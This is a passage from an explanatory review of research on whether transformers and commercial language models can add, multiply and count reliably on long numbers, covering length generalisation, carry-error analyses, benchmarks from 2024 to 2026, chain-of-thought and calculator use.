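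Their experiments agree with this for sums of two numbers. Transformers with three or five layers stayed above 94% accuracy up to 32 digits, at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Lower precision reduced accuracy much more when the networks added three numbers or multiplied. In all these experiments, the networks trained on problems of the same lengths as those in the test, so the results don't show whether they could handle longer ones.

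A network also has to match the digits that belong to the same column. People can see the columns when they write one number under the other, but a transformer has to work them out from each token's position in the text. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits never had to locate a 21st digit during training.

### Having room for the rule and learning it

The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Many different settings of the parameters give the right answer to every sum of up to 12 digits but give different answers to 13-digit sums. If the training examples stop at 12 digits, they don't penalise the settings that fail on longer sums.

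Papailiopoulos's contest for the smallest adding transformer ranks entries with trained parameters separately from those with hand-set ones, because a hand-set entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would discover it. In October 2026, *Infinity Machine* reported that an AI agent had taken eight minutes to design an entry with only five parameters. The entry got all 10,010 test sums right.

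Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, made the same comparison inside ordinary language models. An AI agent, Claude Code, wrote an adding mechanism directly into two small Qwen2.5 models as extra attention heads and MLP neurons. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. Rivadeneira Quintero separately trained the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 25,600 sums from the same range, using a common method that adds a small set of trainable parameters.

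| Digits | Mechanism written by the agent | Training on examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 12 | 100% | 91.5% |
| 13 to 20 | 100% | 13.0% |
| 21 to 30 | 100% | 0.0% |

All ten of the agent's attempts, five for each model, scored 100% at every length. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, which already knew how to add, while the trained model had to learn from a fairly small set of examples. Still, it shows that the model could implement a method that works on numbers much longer than 12 digits, and that ordinary training on short sums didn't produce one.

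According to the agent's own reports, even the written mechanism can fail when enough columns in a row sum to 9. The number needed ranges from five to eight, depending on the attempt. Only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums contains a run of five such columns, so a test on random sums would usually miss the problem.

The added parts are a real arithmetic component in some respects, since they have a known location and switch on only when the prompt has the right form. But the model can't use them for a calculation that would help with any other prompt, so they would do badly on the test of reuse.

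### Training on short sums and testing on long ones

Length generalisation means success on numbers longer than any seen in training. Much of the early progress came from giving networks better information about each digit's position. *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (Patriota, 2024) describes the best-known case, in which McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in its own number. Networks trained this way on 20-digit numbers reached about 99% accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits. Patriota trained a tiny model differently and found no errors in tests on numbers of up to 1,000 digits.

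Such results can be fragile. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports more than 98% accuracy at 100 digits after training on up to 40, but this was the best of ten runs. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, format changes such as reversed digits and special position labels work well in networks trained from scratch, but developers often can't apply them to a large model that has already been trained.

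Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, kept a standard transformer and changed the training. Their method relies on the ability of a network trained on n-digit sums to often solve sums with n + 1 digits. A network with 14 million parameters first learned from 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits in reverse order. In each later round it answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers. It reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy, although the researchers gave it no correct answers for sums longer than 16 digits.

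For numbers written in the usual order, this process started from 10 digits and collapsed after a few rounds because the network was learning from its own mistakes. Many of the wrong answers were too short. When the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

Multiplication with written steps needed stricter filtering. Five networks answered each problem, and the researchers kept only answers on which at least four agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training answers for five-digit by six-digit products from 31% to 93.3%. With this filter and the length filter, the networks progressed from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers, and with a faster schedule they reached ten digits.

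This is good evidence that a network can extend its own arithmetic a long way, but not yet that it can do arithmetic on numbers of any length, because it needed more training for each extension. A person who has learned the rule on 16-digit numbers can apply it to 100-digit numbers without further lessons.

New designs continue to make partial progress. In *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), the best network scored 87.2% on sums of 33 to 48 digits, longer than those it was trained on. But it was given the correct earlier digits as it wrote each answer, which is easier than producing the whole answer alone.

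### Does the same circuit handle longer numbers?

A model with one procedure for all lengths should use the same parts for short and long sums. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested this in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They sorted additions into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered in each class.

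Sun and colleagues say in their summary that the model adds four-digit and eight-digit numbers in substantially different ways, but their detailed results suggest that how the operands' lengths compare matters more than how long they are. The heads fell into three broad patterns: one for operands of equal length, one for sums with a single-digit operand, and one for the rest. Four-digit plus four-digit and eight-digit plus eight-digit sums both belong to the equal-length group. One-digit plus one-digit sums had a pattern of their own, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the model remembers those. The model also did better when the longer number came first, although the order doesn't change the sum.

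Sun and colleagues studied only attention heads and left out the MLP layers, assuming that these mainly store facts. Later work has found that MLP neurons do much of the calculating. Attention heads fetch the digits, and the matching digits are in different places when the operands have different lengths. So the three patterns may be three ways of lining up the digits for the same calculation. The study is evidence against a single procedure for the whole task, but it leaves open whether the calculating part changes with length.

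### Six models on sums of up to 100 digits

The most systematic test of long addition in commercial models is "AI-rithmetic", which Bie and colleagues published in February 2026. They used 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers the same length, and asked each model to write only the answer. They tested six models without tools: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code.

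Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. GPT-5 stayed above roughly 70% up to 100 digits. This is far beyond GPT-3, which got only 9.3% of five-digit sums right, but the length of the numbers still limits GPT-5's arithmetic.

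Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers:

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

#### Misaligned numbers

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. An answer has almost no chance of passing this test by accident. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were misalignments.

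The size of the shift seems to depend on how many digits a token holds. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often made shifts of three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma, whose tokens hold one digit, most often made shifts of one.

GPT-5 was also clearly more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a 99-digit number fills 33 tokens, while a 100-digit number leaves one digit over in a token of its own. That last token produces a carry at 10 instead of 1,000. The pattern fits Singh and Strouse's finding that grouping digits from the right helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall, so longer tokens aren't bad in themselves.

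A model that misaligns digits is probably not using a reliable general procedure for addition. A person adding on paper lines the numbers up once, and their length makes little difference.

#### Borderline carries

The other common mistake, and the main one for Claude Opus 4.1, is the close-carry error, in which the model wrongly carries or fails to carry from a column that comes to 9 or 10. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum come to one of these totals.

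*Close enough?* describes an explanation that Wen and colleagues proposed for errors in ten-digit addition, called noisy quantisation. Suppose a model doesn't work out the carry column by column but estimates it as a single quantity, by adding up the column sums to the right with smaller and smaller weights:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + ...

Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column, r₂ is the digit sum of the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the thousands digit of 4445 + 5555, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.010 = 1.000, which gives a carry, while for 4444 + 5555 it is 0.999, which doesn't. An error of just over 0.001 in the second estimate is enough to produce a false carry, and each further column that sums to 9 makes the margin ten times smaller. In most sums the estimate is much further from a whole number, so the same error doesn't change the carry.

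Close-carry errors in the larger models look much like this, although Bie and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. If it is right, these models have learned a smooth approximation to the carrying rule that works for most sums of any length but fails in borderline cases.

#### How small errors add up

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of these errors. A language model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with n borderline carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%:

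| Length of the numbers | Borderline carries | Sums entirely right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 digits | 5 | 90% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 74% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 67% |
| 1,000 digits | 200 | 2% |

To test the model, they took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and set p to match each system's overall error rate. Since this guarantees a match on the overall rate, the test is whether the model also predicts where the first mistake falls. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly i correct borderline carries before the first error should be p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed pattern was often close to this, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was that several systems made fewer mistakes than expected at the last borderline carry.

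The steady error rate matters for the claim about unbounded arithmetic because it means that the models don't get worse at carrying further along the number, as they would if they had never learned to handle long sums. They resemble someone who knows the rule and sometimes slips, except that their errors cluster where an approximate method would fail, while a careless person's would be spread across the columns. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models rely on error-prone strategies, which seems right for the models they tested.

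### Scores in 2026

The models in "AI-rithmetic" date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally measures the change by giving each model seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. In May 2025 the best models solved six of the seven, and none solved the last. In the update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

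An exact 18-digit product was far beyond any model a few years earlier, but the test is too small to show the extent of the ability. It repeats the same seven problems, and the operands of the hardest one are so memorable that its answer probably appears in many texts. The improvement on that problem is also uncertain, because the 2025 version of the test marked answers against a value the software had rounded.

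Other tests from 2026 show how much accuracy depends on the model. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, July 2026) scores the difficulty of a multiplication by counting the digits in both numbers and multiplying that total by the count of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 10 × 10 = 100. Accuracy was often close to zero for scores above 100. The hardest multiplication in sanand0's test scores 18 × 18 = 324, and three models got it right every time.

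Small models are still poor at multiplication when they have to answer immediately. *Close enough?* reported in October 2026 that five models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters got between 25% and 61% right on a set of multiplication problems up to three digits by four digits. Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 40% on two-digit by two-digit problems to 0.8% on three-digit by four-digit ones.

Unlike errors in addition, their mistakes didn't fit noisy quantisation. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing. This would make sense if the model stored the digit on several circles and the circle of period 2 was the most reliable. The effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

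### Writing out the steps

These scores can mix three abilities: answering at once, writing out steps before answering, and calling a calculator. Only the first depends entirely on what the network can do in the forward passes that produce the answer. Many recent models also write reasoning that the user never sees, so asking for "just the answer" doesn't guarantee that a model answers at once. Bie and colleagues don't report how much hidden reasoning their models could use, and some models in sanand0's test used tricks such as splitting a large number into easier parts.

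Written steps help because they give the model more forward passes and a place to keep intermediate results. The model can add from right to left, as taught in school, and read each carry from its own text. Each step is then a sum of single digits, which even a model that can barely add can do.

In this way, a model that can only handle numbers of limited length internally can follow a procedure that works for any number that fits in its context, the stretch of text it can read at once. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong, so each time the model has to find the right pair of digits, copy the carry correctly and avoid skipping a column.

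Networks trained on written steps can apply them to longer numbers than those they trained on. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), transformers trained on written steps for sums of up to 50 digits did well on sums of up to 100 digits. The self-improving networks also wrote out partial products when they multiplied, and when they failed, they had often skipped one or more steps.

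Models without this special training do much worse. Rivadeneira Quintero found that the unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B, when prompted to work step by step, solved 15% of 15-digit sums and none of the 20-digit ones. On the 20-digit sums, 19 of its 20 attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which pools direct answers with written reasoning, reports accuracy between 97.7% and 99.6% on two-digit sums and lower accuracy on four- and six-digit ones. A longer chain of carries didn't consistently make sums of the same length harder.

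*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tests whether these models just lack a good procedure by giving open models an exact rule for adding one column at a time. Each model answered the same 700 sums, of 5 to 35 digits, in three ways: directly, with its own written steps, and with the supplied rule. Even with the rule, accuracy fell with length, and most models did worse with it than with the better of the other two methods at almost every length. One model got the new carry right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always given the same answer, and the new digit right in only 14.2%.

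So even with the rule in the prompt, the model must be able to carry out each step reliably in the form the rule prescribes. The stronger models of 2026 evidently do this much better, at least when multiplying nine-digit numbers.

### Calling a calculator

Code execution removes most of the difficulty. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% at lengths where every model without tools made many mistakes. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

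Passing the calculation to an external tool is the most dependable way to get correct sums from a language model, and commercial systems often do this for large calculations. The model only has to call the tool when a calculation is needed and copy the numbers accurately. Because the calculation happens outside the network, correct answers obtained this way are not evidence of an internal arithmetic component.

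### Losing count

Counting is a simpler test of whether a model can repeat a step indefinitely, because the model only has to add 1 each time. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The models were almost perfect up to a certain number, then failed abruptly, often guessing round numbers. Dai and Fan concluded that a model has a finite set of internal states for counting, like a person counting on their fingers, and loses track when it runs out of them.

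Their larger, revised study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), covers 205 models. Half of the measured limits were 50 items or fewer, and the highest was 627. Letting models reason before answering did not change the typical limit, although they wrote about 224 times as much text. The limit also depended on how the items looked. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

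The revision describes the models' internal processing differently. In six open models, probes on the early layers still picked up a signal that grew with the true count beyond the limit, though more weakly than before it. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose. The models still held a rough count, but the later layers failed to turn it into an exact answer, so the models hadn't simply run out of states.

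If a model had a general adding component that it could apply as often as it needed, it should be able to add 1 a thousand times as easily as fifty times. The counting limits are a problem for that idea. But counting identical items is harder than column addition in one respect, because a model that writes down a running total has no way to mark which item it has reached. Dai and Fan found that reasoning helps when the running value has a name or a place in the text. Three models followed chains of pointers and updates well beyond their counting limits.

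The digits of a random number provide landmarks of this kind, so counting limits don't translate directly into limits on addition. A number made of several hundred identical digits would be harder. When Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a row of identical items, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred. A model that can't copy a number accurately can't enter it into a calculator either.
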